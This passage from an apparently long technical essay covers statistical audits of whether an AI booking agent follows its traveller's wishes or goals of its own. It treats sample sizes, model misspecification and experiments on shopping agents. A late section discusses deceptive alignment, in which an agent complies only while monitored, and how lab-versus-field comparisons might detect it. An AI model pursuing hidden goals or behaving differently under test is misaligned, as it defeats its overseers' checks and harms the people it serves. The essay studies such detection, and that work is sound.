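The agent might also change its aim partway through an episode. If the chance of switching depends only on the current aim, this is a hidden Markov model. Allman and colleagues show that three consecutive choices from the same two-hotel menu are still generically enough for two aims, provided the current aim helps predict the next one. If the agent keeps its aim half the time and otherwise draws again, the correlation between consecutive bookings is half what it would be if the aim never changed. If it always draws again, the correlation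 is zero and the auditor learns nothing from the sequence.

### Using both designs together

Linked choices alone don't remove the label swap, because the formulas treat p and q alike. Changing the principal does remove it. Episodes of three bookings reveal rules that book the Harbour 3/5 and 1/3 of the time for the first traveller, and 4/5 and 1/3 of the time for the traveller who likes the Harbour more. The 1/3 rule appears for both travellers, so it is the agent's own, and its share is the own share. The auditor can find this without seeing any choices by either traveller or assuming a Luce rule.

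This combination also tests the assumption behind the simple ratio, because it gives a separate α for each traveller. If the agent complied less often for one of them, the two values would differ. If the agent's own rule changed with the traveller's wealth, no single rule would fit the bookings for both. The second traveller from the start of this section wouldn't work for this test, because she picks the Harbour a third of the time, as often as the agent does under its own rule, so its bookings for her would show no correlation within episodes.

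The auditor has to record which principal and which episode each booking belongs to. Gupta gives an example of a log that is fully informative if it includes a randomly assigned test condition and completely uninformative without it. The test swaps two actions in the record half the time, so if the log omits the condition, each action appears equally often whatever the customers want. Deleting the episode numbers from an agent's log loses just as much information, because the first two agents in the table above then become indistinguishable.

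## How many choices an audit needs

So far we have assumed that the auditor knows every choice probability exactly. A real auditor has to estimate them from a finite number of choices, and small errors in these estimates can cause large errors in the estimated own share. The number of choices needed depends mainly on whether the auditor wants to detect an own share, measure it, or describe the preferences behind it.

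### Sampling error with two menus

Take the first traveller's agent again, with u = (1, 2/3, 1/3), v = (1, 2, 3) and α = 1/2. The auditor knows ρH and collects n independent choices from the full menu and n from the menu with just the Harbour and the Station. Let a and b be the agent's booking rates for the Harbour and the Station on the full menu, and t its rate for the Harbour on the pair. The agent's own instability is then

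Δ = a(1 − t) − bt.

The delta method approximates the error in Δ by treating its formula as linear near the true values. An error in a changes Δ by 8/15 of that error, an error in b by −7/15, and an error in t by −2/3. Combining these with the usual variances of sample frequencies gives Δ a variance of 562/(2025n). Its standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is therefore about 0.53/√n.

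The true Δ is 1/45, so an audit needs 2,248 choices per menu for Δ to be two standard errors from zero. Even then, about half of audits would get an estimate below two standard errors. For an 80% chance of an estimate above that threshold, the auditor needs about 4,500 choices per menu.

Estimating α is harder. If e(a), e(b) and e(t) are the errors in the three rates, Suleymanov's ratio Δ/Φ has an error of approximately

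[ρA(y,T)e(a) − ρA(x,T)e(b) − (ρA(x,S) + ρA(y,S))e(t)] ÷ Φ(ρH,ρA).

In the example, the error in α is (2/3 e(a) − 1/3 e(b) − 1/2 e(t)) ÷ (4/45), and the small denominator magnifies every error. The standard error of α is about 5.45/√n, so reducing it to 0.05 takes 11,900 choices per menu. After 23,800 choices across the two menus, the auditor could say only that α is probably between 0.4 and 0.6.

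### Cheaper designs

Other designs give the same standard error of 0.05 for the same agent, at very different costs.

| What the auditor offers | Choices per menu or principal | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Full menu; Station and Garden | 17,300 | 34,600 |
| All four menus | 7,240 | 28,950 |
| Full menu; Harbour and Station | 11,900 | 23,800 |
| Harbour, Station and five hotels like the Garden; Harbour and Station | 5,000 | 10,000 |
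| Harbour and Station, for two travellers who pick the Harbour 3/5 and 1/3 of the time | 2,650 | 5,300 |
| Harbour and Station, for one principal who always wants the Harbour and one who never does | 145 | 290 |

The figure for all four menus assumes maximum likelihood estimation, which selects the parameter values that make the observed choices most probable. Pooling the menus this way requires fewer choices per menu but more in total, because each choice from the two extra menus carries less information about α. These menus are still worth including because the auditor can use them to test the model.

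Adding hotels to one menu helps more because it makes the contrast between the two menus clearer. When five hotels like the Garden are on offer, the agent's own rule rarely picks the Harbour or the Station, so most bookings at those two follow the traveller's rule. When only the Harbour and the Station are on offer, each rule accounts for half of the bookings.

Changing the principal requires even fewer choices, because the auditor compares two booking rates directly. The last row shows how much using a principal with extreme tastes reduces the number needed. But a request for one particular hotel is unusually easy to follow, so the compliance the auditor measures may not carry over to a traveller with milder tastes.

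All these figures assume independent choices. If the agent keeps one aim for an episode of three bookings, its bookings on the pair have a correlation of about 0.07, and the auditor needs about 14% more bookings to estimate the booking rate with the same precision.

They also assume that the auditor knows ρH. If the auditor instead puts the traveller's observed booking frequencies on the full menu and the pair into the formula, the audit needs 27,550 choices per menu from the agent and as many from the traveller. Most of the increase comes from chance violations of IIA in her record. If she follows a Luce rule, the auditor can remove these violations by first fitting her weights to all her choices. With 1,000 of her choices per menu, 17,200 of the agent's are then enough. At the pace of the subjects in McCausland and colleagues' lottery experiment, she would need more than two hours to make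 her 2,000 choices.

### Detecting, measuring and describing

An auditor who only wants to know whether the agent departs from its principal needs far less data. On the full menu, the traveller books the Harbour half the time and the agent books it a third of the time. That gap is two standard errors from zero after 36 choices. With another 320 choices from the same menu, the auditor could estimate the lower limit on the own share, 1/3, with a standard error of 0.05. This limit doesn't depend on the Luce rule.

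With field data, the auditor has to detect a second rule from the IIA violation alone, which is why detection takes 2,248 choices per menu. In the laboratory, the auditor can rule out full compliance from a gap between ρAI and ρH, and can use an IIA violation to rule out α = 0, which shows that the agent sometimes follows the traveller.

The table shows how the number of choices needed grows as the same agent becomes more compliant. The first two columns of figures give the number needed for a difference of two standard errors. "Measure" means a standard error of one tenth of the own share, and "describe" means a standard error of about 23% on v's odds between the Garden and the Harbour.

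| Own share | Detect a departure from ρH (full menu only) | Detect a second rule in field data (per menu) | Measure the own share (per menu) | Describe v (per menu) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 36 | 2,250 | 11,900 | 11,900 |
| 10% | 900 | 21,900 | 336,000 | 328,000 |
| 1% | 90,000 | 1.9 million | 34 million | 33 million |

Even the first row gives only a rough description of v. The true odds are 3 to 1 in favour of the Garden, but a 95% interval would run from about 1.9 to 4.7. In the last row, measuring the share takes 68 million choices across the two menus, nearly four times as many as Chang and colleagues collected from each model.

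The standard error of α barely changes down the table. It is 5.45/√n when α is one half and about 5.8/√n when α is close to one. An error of 0.05 matters little when the own share is 50%, but it makes an estimate of 1% useless. The agent's own goals, v, are also harder to describe when the own share is small, because recovering ρA involves dividing by 1 − α. This multiplies any error by 2 when the own share is 50% and by 100 when it is 1%.

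The delta method also becomes unreliable for such agents, because Φ approaches zero. With an own share of 10% and 11,900 choices per menu, Φ is only 1.6 standard errors from zero. The estimate of Φ would have the wrong sign in about one audit in 20, and the estimate of α could then be far outside the range from 0 to 1.

Much of this difficulty comes from the traveller's own randomness. If she sometimes books the Garden herself, a few extra Garden bookings are hard to tell from chance. A synthetic principal that always wants the Harbour removes this randomness, so every booking at the Station must come from the agent's own rule. With the two extreme principals from the previous table, measuring the own share to within a tenth of its value takes about 145 choices per principal when the share is 50%, 940 when it is 10% and 9,940 when it is 1%. The number of choices grows roughly in proportion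 to one over the own share, instead of one over its square.

### When v is close to u

The agent's own preferences are also hard to identify when they resemble the traveller's. Suppose v gives all three hotels equal weight and α is still one half. The original two-menu design then needs about 426,000 choices per menu for a standard error of 0.05 on α, 36 times as many as before. The formula for Φ(ρH,ρA) multiplies two differences that both shrink as v approaches u. When v is already close to u, halving the distance between them cuts Φ to about a quarter and multiplies the number of choices needed by about 16.

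Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax Optimal Rate for Parameter Estimation in Multivariate Deviated Models*, found the same pattern in a general setting. They studied mixtures of a known component and an unknown one, which corresponds to laboratory data with ρH known. Let s be the share of the unknown component, d its distance from the known one, and n the number of observations. If both components come from the same suitably regular family, then, apart from logarithmic factors,

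error in the share ≈ constant ÷ (d²√n),

error in the unknown component ≈ constant ÷ (s·d·√n).

Their proofs concern continuous measurements, not choices from menus, but the hotel figures behave in the same way. They also ran simulations in which the two components had clearly different shapes. With s fixed at one half, the error in the estimated mean of the unknown component shrank in proportion to n^(−0.5). When s shrank in proportion to n^(−1/4), the error fell much more slowly, in proportion to n^(−0.27).

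If s is exactly zero and the unknown component can't reproduce the known one, the estimated share still approaches zero at the usual 1/√n rate. *On Parameter Estimation in Deviated Gaussian Mixture of Experts* (2024) proves this for a related model. So an auditor may be able to establish that an agent's own share is tiny without learning what the agent would do with a larger one.

With field data, neither component is known, and the error shrinks more slowly as the number of observations, n, grows. Chen (1995) put the error at n to the power −1/4 when the analyst doesn't know how many components there are. Heinrich and Kahn (2015), in *Optimal rates for finite mixture estimation*, found a mistake in Chen's proof and showed that the best possible worst-case rate for two components that may nearly coincide is n to the power −1/6. At that rate, halving the error takes 64 times as many observations,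 compared with 4 times at the usual rate.

They illustrate this with two mixtures that are very hard to tell apart. The first has two equally common components, at −0.2 and 0.2. The second has 80% of its weight at −0.1 and 20% at 0.4. Both have a mean of zero and a mean square of 0.04, and they first differ in the mean cube. By their argument, no test could reliably distinguish the two with a million observations, although the smaller share is 50% in the first and 20% in the second.

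The same kind of expansion applies to two Luce rules with similar weights. As choices accumulate, an auditor can estimate first the average of the two sets of weights, then how far apart they are, and finally how often the agent uses each. Heinrich and Kahn's theorem assumes a single unknown number per component, so the exact rate may differ for hotels, but an auditor should expect to need far fewer choices to find evidence of a second rule than to measure how often the agent uses it.

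These are worst-case rates. For any fixed mixture, Heinrich and Kahn construct an estimator whose error eventually falls at the usual 1/√n rate, but reaching that rate can take many observations. If three components all lie within a distance δ of one another, an estimate with an error of δ takes about δ⁻¹⁰ observations, so bringing them ten times closer together multiplies the number needed by ten billion. The rate also depends on how many components the analyst fits. Ho and Nguyen (2015), in *Identifiability and optimal rates of convergence for parameters of multiple types*, give a rate of 1/√n with the right number and n^(−1/4) with too many.

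Heinrich and Kahn advise experimenters to keep the components far apart, even if this leaves them with much less data. For an auditor, that means looking for menus on which the traveller and the agent are likely to disagree strongly.

### Longer lists of options

Tang gives one of the few sample-size guarantees for mixtures of two Luce rules. With m options, an algorithm can use on the order of m³/ε² choices to estimate every weight under both rules to within a relative error of ε, with high probability. Doubling the number of hotels therefore multiplies the bound by eight, and halving the permitted error multiplies it by four. The bound leaves out a constant, so an auditor can't use it to calculate how many choices to collect.

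The result also requires the auditor to know α, so it doesn't cover the own share. The mixture must be identifiable, and the agent must choose every option equally often, up to a constant factor. This rules out cases where the agent almost never books one of the hotels.

The cube comes partly from the algorithm's long menus, on which the agent books each hotel only about 1/m of the time. The proof needs the error in estimating each of these probabilities to be small relative to the probability itself. Equal mixtures are much easier, because Tang shows that the method of Chierichetti and colleagues needs only on the order of 1/ε² choices from menus of two and three hotels, however many hotels there are in total. Tang left open whether small menus would also be enough for unequal mixtures.

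### Finding the best fit

With more than a few menus, an auditor would normally fit the mixture by maximum likelihood. The likelihood of a mixture can have several peaks, so a program may stop at one that isn't the highest. *Semiparametric inference on identification sets in choice modeling* (2026) breaks the search for a mixed logit into steps that update one component at a time. Each step maximizes a function with a single peak, and the procedure converges steadily if it starts close enough to a solution. An auditor who doesn't know where to start should still run it from many starting points.

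*Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Mixtures of Logistic Regressions* (2026) proves that its algorithm converges and gives an upper bound on the statistical error. Logistic regression is the two-option version of logit, so this result is the closest match for an audit in which the agent chooses between two options at a time.

Choosing the number of components is also difficult. *Fast Model Selection and Stable Optimization for Softmax-Gated Multinomial-Logistic Mixture of Experts* (2026) starts with too many and merges similar ones. After merging, the error is of order √(log N/N) for N observations, almost the usual rate. The model lets each component's share depend on the inputs, as it would if an agent complied less often on some menus than on others. But the proof assumes that no share is close to zero, so the result may not hold for an agent that departs from its principal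 once in a hundred choices.

### Testing for an own share of zero

To test for an own share, an analyst can fit the choices twice, once with α fixed at 1 and once with α and v free. The likelihood-ratio statistic is twice the difference between the two log-likelihoods. Samuel Wilks showed in 1938 that in ordinary problems this statistic follows a chi-squared distribution when the simpler model is true, so the analyst can reject that model if the statistic exceeds a standard cutoff.

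Brazzale and Mameli (2022), in *Likelihood Asymptotics in Nonregular Settings*, review the cases where Wilks's theorem fails. The theorem requires the true parameters to lie strictly inside the range of possible values and to be identifiable. An own share of zero violates both conditions, because zero is the lowest possible share and v then has no effect on the choices.

If the auditor already knew v, only the first problem would remain. Sampling error would push the estimated share to its lower limit of zero about half the time, and the statistic would then be exactly zero. The correct 5% cutoff would therefore be 2.71 instead of the usual 3.84, and an auditor who used 3.84 would miss some real departures.

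If v is unknown, the program picks the v that best fits the noise, which tends to make the statistic larger. Brazzale and Mameli describe a mixture of a known and an unknown distribution of compass directions, in which the statistic behaves like the squared maximum of a random process. In mixtures of normal distributions with unknown means and variances, the statistic grows without limit unless the analyst restricts the parameters. *Hypothesis test for normal mixture models* (2009) proposes a modified test for that case, whose statistic has a simple chi-squared distribution.

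The same difficulty arises when an analyst uses the test to choose the number of components. *Who is More Bayesian* (2025), which compares the choices of people and ChatGPT, adds logit types one at a time until a likelihood-ratio test no longer supports adding another. With standard cutoffs, the actual error rate of such a test would differ from its stated rate.

Brazzale and Mameli mention the parametric bootstrap as one remedy. The auditor simulates many sets of choices from a fully compliant agent, fits the mixture to each, and checks how often the simulated statistic exceeds the real one. Simulating choices takes little compute, so this is practical even for a large audit.

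An auditor can also avoid fitting a mixture. With laboratory data, the auditor can test directly whether the agent's frequencies match ρH. With field data, the auditor can compare a single Luce rule with a model that leaves every choice probability free. Neither test involves v, so the ordinary chi-squared distribution applies if there are enough choices per menu. However, these tests have less power than the bootstrap test on large designs. For the 81 menus in the earlier plan for 18 hotels, the field test has 112 degrees of freedom, and its power is spread over many departures from the Luce rule that no mixture of two rules could produce. The bootstrap test checks only for a second rule, so it is more likely to detect one that the agent seldom uses.

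## Agents that the mixture model misdescribes

The Luce Alignment Model describes an agent that follows either u or v in each choice, with the same probabilities on every menu. An agent may choose differently, and depending on how it does, an auditor may report a goal the agent doesn't have or miss one it does, even with unlimited data.

### Blended goals

An agent may weigh two goals against each other in every choice instead of alternating between them. For example, it could give each hotel the weight √(u × v). With u = (1, 2/3, 1/3) and v = (1, 2, 3), the blended weights are 1, √(4/3) ≈ 1.155 and 1. The table compares this agent with one that alternates evenly between the same two goals.

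| Menu | Alternating agent | Blending agent |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour, Station, Garden | 33.3%, 33.3%, 33.3% | 31.7%, 36.6%, 31.7% |
| Harbour, Station | 46.7%, 53.3% | 46.4%, 53.6% |
| Harbour, Garden | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% |
| Station, Garden | 53.3%, 46.7% | 53.6%, 46.4% |

The blending agent has fixed weights, so its choices satisfy IIA. They also differ from the traveller's, so the laboratory theorem gives α = 0. The auditor would report that the agent ignores the traveller and is almost indifferent among the hotels, even though it weighs her wishes equally with its own. An agent with weights u^0.99 × v^0.01, which hardly departs from her wishes, would also get α = 0.

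A second principal is enough to show that this is wrong, because an agent with α = 0 would make the same bookings for everyone. If θ is the weight that the agent gives to its principal's wishes, the odds between two hotels x and y satisfy

log[ρAI(x,S)/ρAI(y,S)] = θ · log[u(x)/u(y)] + (1 − θ) · log[v(x)/v(y)].

The last term doesn't depend on the principal, so changing the principal moves the agent's log-odds along a straight line with slope θ. An alternating agent's probabilities, by contrast, move along a straight line with slope α. Here are both agents choosing between the Harbour and the Station for four travellers, with θ and α both equal to one half.

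| Traveller picks the Harbour | Her log-odds | Alternating agent books it | Blending agent books it | Blending agent's log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33.3% | −0.69 | 33.3% | 33.3% | −0.69 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 46.7% | 46.4% | −0.14 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 56.7% | 58.6% | 0.35 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 66.2% | 87.6% | 1.95 |

Bookings for the first two travellers can't separate the agents, because a line fits any two points on either scale. But an auditor who already knew the alternating agent's line would need only about 20 bookings for the last traveller to see a gap of two standard errors.

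The two extreme principals from the last section's most efficient design would be a poor choice here. If one always wants the Harbour and the other never does, the blending agent's own goal can't outweigh either demand, so the agent obeys both completely and the ratio of differences gives a compliance of 1. The same agent gets a compliance of 0 from the Δ/Φ formula, 0.49 from the first two travellers in the table and 1 from the extreme principals.

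Log-odds also help the auditor interpret the agent with weights 9, 4 and 1, which had an own share of one under the Luce assumption. If the agent squares the weights of every principal it serves, its log-odds have a slope of 2 against the principal's and no constant term. The auditor can then see that the agent exaggerates its principals' tastes and adds none of its own.

Two results give reason to expect blending. In 2015, Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay showed that, under a standard model of limited attention, people choose by a kind of logit in which their prior beliefs also affect each option's weight. An agent's default leanings could serve as those beliefs. The usual objective for training language models on human feedback has a similar optimum, which multiplies the original model's probabilities by an exponential function of the reward.

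### IIA violations without a second goal

The opposite mistake is to infer two goals when the agent has only one. Suppose a traveller is indifferent between the Harbour and the Station, so her agent books each half the time. Then the Annex opens, a near copy of the Station. The agent still books the Harbour half the time and splits the rest evenly between the Station and the Annex. The odds of booking the Harbour rather than the Station have changed from 1:1 to 2:1, although the agent still has only one goal.

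With field data, a mixture of two Luce rules can fit these choices as closely as desired. Half the choices would use weights that put the Harbour far above the other two, and half would use weights that put it far below. The auditor would then report two strongly opposed goals and an own share of one half. To detect this mistake, the auditor can offer three kinds of hotel, each with a near copy. The agent gives each kind a third of its bookings, however many copies are on the menu, and no mixture of two Luce rules can produce this pattern.

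The problem shows up sooner in laboratory data. Suppose the principal is synthetic and gives the three hotels equal weight. The Δ/Φ formula returns α = 1, which should mean that the agent's record matches the principal's. But the two records differ on the full menu, which the bounded instability axiom rules out.

Limited attention can also break IIA. An agent might share the traveller's ranking (Harbour, then Station, then Garden) and always book the best hotel it notices. It notices each hotel independently with probability one half, and rereads the list if it notices none. The traveller almost always picks the best hotel available.

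| Hotels compared | Agent's odds, full menu | Agent's odds, as a pair | α from the Δ/Φ formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour and Station | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 0 |
| Station and Garden | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 0 |
| Harbour and Garden | 4 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 1/2 |

An auditor who checked only the last row would report a compliance of one half for an agent that wants exactly what the traveller wants. The other rows show that the mixture model doesn't fit. To test for inattention directly, the auditor could have the agent write out every hotel before booking and see whether the departures disappear.

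Kashaev, Lazzati and Xiao (2023) show in *Peer Effects in Consideration and Preferences* that choice data can separate attention from preferences even when the menu never changes. In their model, peers can affect what a chooser notices or likes, and a sequence of choices is enough to recover both attention and preferences. They applied the model to tea chains' expansion decisions and found evidence that the chains considered only some of their options.

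Other single-goal models allow IIA to fail. Steverson, Brandenburger and Glimcher (2017) study choosers whose brains scale the value of each option by the values of the others on offer. *Weighted Linear Discrete Choice*, by Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, gives every option a salience as well as a utility, which lets market shares shift as the menu changes. An IIA violation is therefore only weak evidence of a second goal until the auditor has tested the mixture model's other predictions.

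List order is easier to control. Suppose an agent obeys the traveller in 80% of its choices and books whichever hotel comes first in the other 20%. If the list is always alphabetical, the agent appears to have an own share of 20% and a strong preference for the Garden. If the list is reversed, the apparent preference is for the Station. Shuffling the list makes every hotel equally likely to come first, so v looks flat and the auditor no longer infers a preference for a particular hotel. But the estimated own share is still 20%, because the agent still books whichever hotel comes first. To detect this, the auditor also has to record each hotel's position and check whether the agent books it more often when it is listed first.

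### Errors that look like goals

A flat v can also come from lapses, in which the agent picks a hotel at random. An agent may also err by following the traveller's wishes less consistently than she does. For example, its weights might be √u, which gives 1, 0.82 and 0.58. The comparison here is with an agent that uses u in half its choices and lapses in the other half.

| Menu | Lapses half the time | Uses √u every time |
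|---|---|---|
| Harbour, Station, Garden | 41.7%, 33.3%, 25.0% | 41.8%, 34.1%, 24.1% |
| Harbour, Station | 55.0%, 45.0% | 55.1%, 44.9% |
| Harbour, Garden | 62.5%, 37.5% | 63.4%, 36.6% |
| Station, Garden | 58.3%, 41.7% | 58.6%, 41.4% |

The two agents' choice probabilities differ by at most one percentage point on every menu, and neither agent has a goal of its own. But the mixture model assigns the first an own share of 1/2 and the second, which satisfies IIA, an own share of 1. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask whether a mostly accurate model of behaviour is enough for a mostly accurate estimate of the goals behind it. In this example, it is clearly not enough for a mostly accurate estimate of the own share.

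The auditor can recognise lapses by adding an option that no plausible goal would favour, such as a room identical to another but $50 more expensive. An agent that lapses will sometimes book it. Giving the agent more time to reason should also make lapses rarer, whereas an agent with a stable preference for one hotel chain may keep booking that chain.

The less consistent agent is harder to interpret. Its log-odds move half as far as its principal's and are zero whenever she is indifferent. An agent that gave equal weight to her wishes and to a goal of its own that values every hotel the same would behave identically. The two descriptions predict the same bookings for every principal, so the auditor may not need to choose between them.

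### Misread menus and misread wishes

An agent can also want the right thing but misunderstand what is on offer. In *Choice via AI* (Kops and Tsakas, 2026), someone asks for the most interesting economics paper on political polarization and gets one from the *Annual Review of Political Science*, because the AI counts more papers as economics than the person does. In the paper's model, the agent replaces each menu with its own interpretation and picks its favourite from that. In one of the paper's examples, with hotels in place of letters, an agent ranks the Harbour above the Station and the Station above the Garden.

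| Menu offered | Menu as the agent reads it | Agent books |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour | Station | Station |
| Station | Garden | Garden |
| Garden | Harbour | Harbour |
| Harbour, Station | Station, Garden | Station |
| Station, Garden | Harbour, Garden | Harbour |
| Harbour, Garden | Harbour, Station | Harbour |
| All three | All three | Harbour |

If the auditor discarded the bookings of hotels that weren't on offer, the remaining ones would look inconsistent, because the agent picks the Station over the Harbour when they are the only two, and the Harbour when the Garden is there too. The cause is what the agent takes each hotel to be. The first three rows show this, although menus with one hotel are useless in a mixture model. An auditor who missed that cause might well attribute the inconsistency to two goals.

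This works if the agent consistently mistakes each hotel for a different one. If it can also overlook hotels or mistake several for the same one, its choices only partly identify its preferences. Suppose it books the Station from a short list and the Harbour from a longer list that includes the short one. Kops and Tsakas assume that adding hotels to a list never makes the agent stop considering one it had considered before, so it still considered the Station and must prefer the Harbour. Such comparisons may leave some pairs of hotels unranked, and the agent's ranking could differ from the traveller's even if every recommendation suits her. If the agent always books something on the list but may ignore any of the other hotels, its choices reveal nothing about its preferences.

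Their model has no randomness, but a similar confusion can match the mixture exactly. Suppose an agent always uses the traveller's weights of 3, 2 and 1, but mixes up the listings of the Harbour and the Garden in half its choices. In those choices, it effectively gives the three hotels weights of 1, 2 and 3, which are the agent's own weights in the first hotel example. This well-meaning agent therefore has the same choice probabilities as that agent on every menu, so more bookings would not help the auditor tell them apart. The auditor could ask the agent to repeat the details of the hotel it is about to book, or change which hotels have similar listings.

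The auditor can also be wrong about which options the agent had, for instance by assuming that the agent saw a page that failed to load. According to Skalse and Abate, Freedman and colleagues found in 2020 that such errors can be catastrophic for inferring goals.

If the agent misunderstands the traveller instead, it will follow the wrong u. The auditor can ask the agent to predict what the traveller would choose for herself, then compare the prediction with what it books for her. The same error in both suggests a misunderstanding, though an agent with its own goals could also distort its predictions. Giving the agent the traveller's exact weights, as Gupta did, is a stronger test.

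### Whether behaviour can separate goals from errors

Telling errors from goals has so far required something besides the choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that this is true in general. They describe behaviour as the result of a goal and a planner, the procedure that turns the goal into actions. For any goal, some planner produces exactly the observed behaviour. They prove this by choosing a planner that ignores the goal and always acts as observed.

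Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations doesn't rule out such explanations, because three useless ones are about as simple as any explanation can be. The agent might have no goal and just follow its habits. It might have the sole goal of doing what it does, and pursue it perfectly. Or it might have the goal of *not* doing what it does, and always choose the worst action for that goal. Describing each explanation takes only a few more lines of code than describing the behaviour itself.

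Reversing both the goal and the planner also leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost no complexity. For example, an agent that accepts the traveller's weights but applies them in reverse would make the same bookings as Suleymanov's adversarial agent, which has v proportional to 1/u, so the auditor can't tell from the choices whether the agent opposes the traveller or has a sign wrong.

The argument is about people, so it also applies to the traveller. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. We wouldn't conclude that the student wanted to miss it. But if a traveller keeps overlooking resort fees, her mistakes become part of the measured u, and an agent that corrects them will look disobedient.

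The weakest step in the argument is the claim that the true goal and planner are more complex than the useless ones. Armstrong and Mindermann defend it informally, by pointing out how much detail an account of human biases needs. It must explain, for example, why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. But the true explanation could be long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. Reasoning like theirs would also imply that simplicity can't separate the laws of physics from the universe's initial conditions, which many people would reject. This objection gives some reason to reject the three useless explanations, but much less reason to reject the reversed one, which is as simple as the true one.

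The other reply is to accept the result and add assumptions, as Armstrong and Mindermann themselves recommend. They think people must make such assumptions whenever they agree about what someone else wants. Shah and colleagues tested two assumptions of this kind on simulated agents that moved around a 14-by-14 grid looking for rewards. Some agents were short-sighted, some were over- or underconfident, and some gave in to nearby temptations. A neural network had to learn how the agents planned and then infer their goals. The score is the reward from acting on the inferred goal, as a percentage of the maximum.

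| What the learner assumed | Average score |
|---|---|
| The agent plans perfectly | 67% |
| The agent plans well, with random noise | 80% |
| The agent's goals are known in some tasks | 90% |
| The agent is close to perfect, with errors to be learned | 86% |
| None of these | 3% |

The last row is what Armstrong and Mindermann would predict. The network could only approximate planning, so the gains in the middle rows came with lower accuracy on agents that planned perfectly. On those agents, the network that knew some of the goals scored 87%, compared with 98% for an exact planning model. Shah and colleagues concluded that combining known biases with learning from data was more promising for the time being. Some evidence also suggests that an imperfect model of errors is useful. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which better models of behaviour reduced the error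 in the inferred goals.

An auditor can adapt the approach with known goals. The agent would first choose among things in which it has no plausible stake, such as numbered boxes with stated values, so that the auditor could observe how it errs. The auditor would then allow for the same errors when analyzing the agent's hotel bookings. This assumes that the agent errs in the same way in both tasks, which becomes less certain as the tasks differ more.

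### Compliance that varies with the menu

Even an agent that alternates cleanly between two goals may not do so at a constant rate. In the influence model of Chambers and colleagues, how much a person follows someone else depends on what is available. If the influence runs only from the traveller to the agent, their formula becomes

ρAI(x,S) = [w(x) + a · ρH(x,S)] ÷ [w(S) + a],

where w(x) is the agent's own weight on x, scaled so that the weights of all the options add up to one, and a is the strength of the traveller's influence. This is still a mixture of ρH and the agent's own Luce rule, but compliance is now a/(w(S) + a). The agent defers less when the menu contains more of what it likes.

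In this example, the traveller has weights 3, 2 and 1, and the agent has w = (1/6, 1/3, 1/2) and a = 1. The last column shows what an auditor would get by using the Δ/Φ formula to compare each pair with the full menu.

| Menu | True compliance | Agent books the first hotel listed here | α from the Δ/Φ formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour, Station, Garden | 1/2 | 1/3 | – |
| Harbour, Station | 2/3 | 23/45 | −1 |
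| Harbour, Garden | 3/5 | 11/20 | 1 |
| Station, Garden | 6/11 | 6/11 | 3/5 |

True compliance stays between 50% and 67%, but the formula's results range from −1 to 1. The formula treats every shift in the odds as an effect of the changing menu, but part of the shift comes from the agent's changing deference. An auditor who used only the third row would wrongly clear the agent. The three pairs together clearly show that a constant α doesn't fit.

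The auditor could then try the influence model. Chambers and colleagues recover *a* by comparing the proportional gain in each option's probability when the menu shrinks. In the example, this gives *a* = 1 for every pair, and the agent's own weights follow from the full menu. They also mention a version in which the degree of influence is the same on every menu, but Suleymanov reports that they could not guarantee a unique answer for it. The Luce Alignment Model is close to that version but allows influence in only one direction.

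If neither model fits, changing the principal is safer. The ratio of differences uses only one menu at a time, so it gives the compliance on that menu regardless of how the agent behaves on others. If the agent does alternate between goals, repeating the measurement on short and long menus would show directly whether it defers less when it has more options.

### Behaviour that differs under test

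An agent may also act differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Suleymanov proposes comparing an agent's compliance in the laboratory with its compliance in the field to measure deceptive alignment, in which an agent behaves well only while someone monitors it.

Because of the label swap described earlier, the auditor can't tell how far compliance fell. In the four-hotel example, compliance in the field could be either 3/4 or 1/4.

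Laboratory data can remove the obstacle if the same traveller appears in both settings. Her own choices in the laboratory reveal u, so the auditor can check which of the two sets from the field matches it. If the set favouring the Park matches, compliance in the field is 3/4. This works even if the agent complied perfectly in the laboratory, making v impossible to find there. With different travellers, the auditor would have to match v instead, which perfect compliance in the laboratory would make impossible.

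A real drop in compliance still wouldn't prove that the agent had recognised the test. Field prompts and hotel lists may be longer, and either difference could make an agent defer less. The auditor could narrow down the cause by keeping the traveller, the menus and the wording fixed, and changing only the signs that someone is watching.

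## What experiments on language-model agents show

Suleymanov's paper contains no data, and none of the experiments below fits a mixture of two choice rules to an agent's choices. The experiments measure parts of Suleymanov's model instead. Some give an agent no instructions and estimate its default preferences, which are the closest thing to v. Others tell the agent what the user wants and measure how far its choices depart from that. A few test whether the choices satisfy IIA. Some of these results put rough limits on an agent's own share.

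### Choices without a principal

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* used a mock shopping site with eight products in each of eight categories, from staplers to washing machines. The default prompt asked the agent to pick something that would suit a typical person. The researchers generated 500 pages per category, randomly varying each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and labels. They tested three language models from 2025 and fitted a logit model to each one's choices, which numbered between 3,756 and 3,953. The table shows how these variations affect a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

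| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating rises by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Gains an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Gains a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |

Position mattered about as much as these features. According to the fitted model, if the page showed eight identical products, GPT-4.1 would pick the top-left one 37% of the time and the bottom-right one 4% of the time. If a product moved from the bottom row to the top, its seller could roughly double the price without Claude Sonnet 4 or GPT-4.1 buying it less often. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the seller could raise the price by only 17%.

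These estimates describe v only if the agent falls back on the same preferences when it departs from a real user's wishes. They also assume a Luce rule, but the experiment couldn't test whether removing one product changes the odds between two others, because every page in a category had the same eight products. And v may not last long. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top row.

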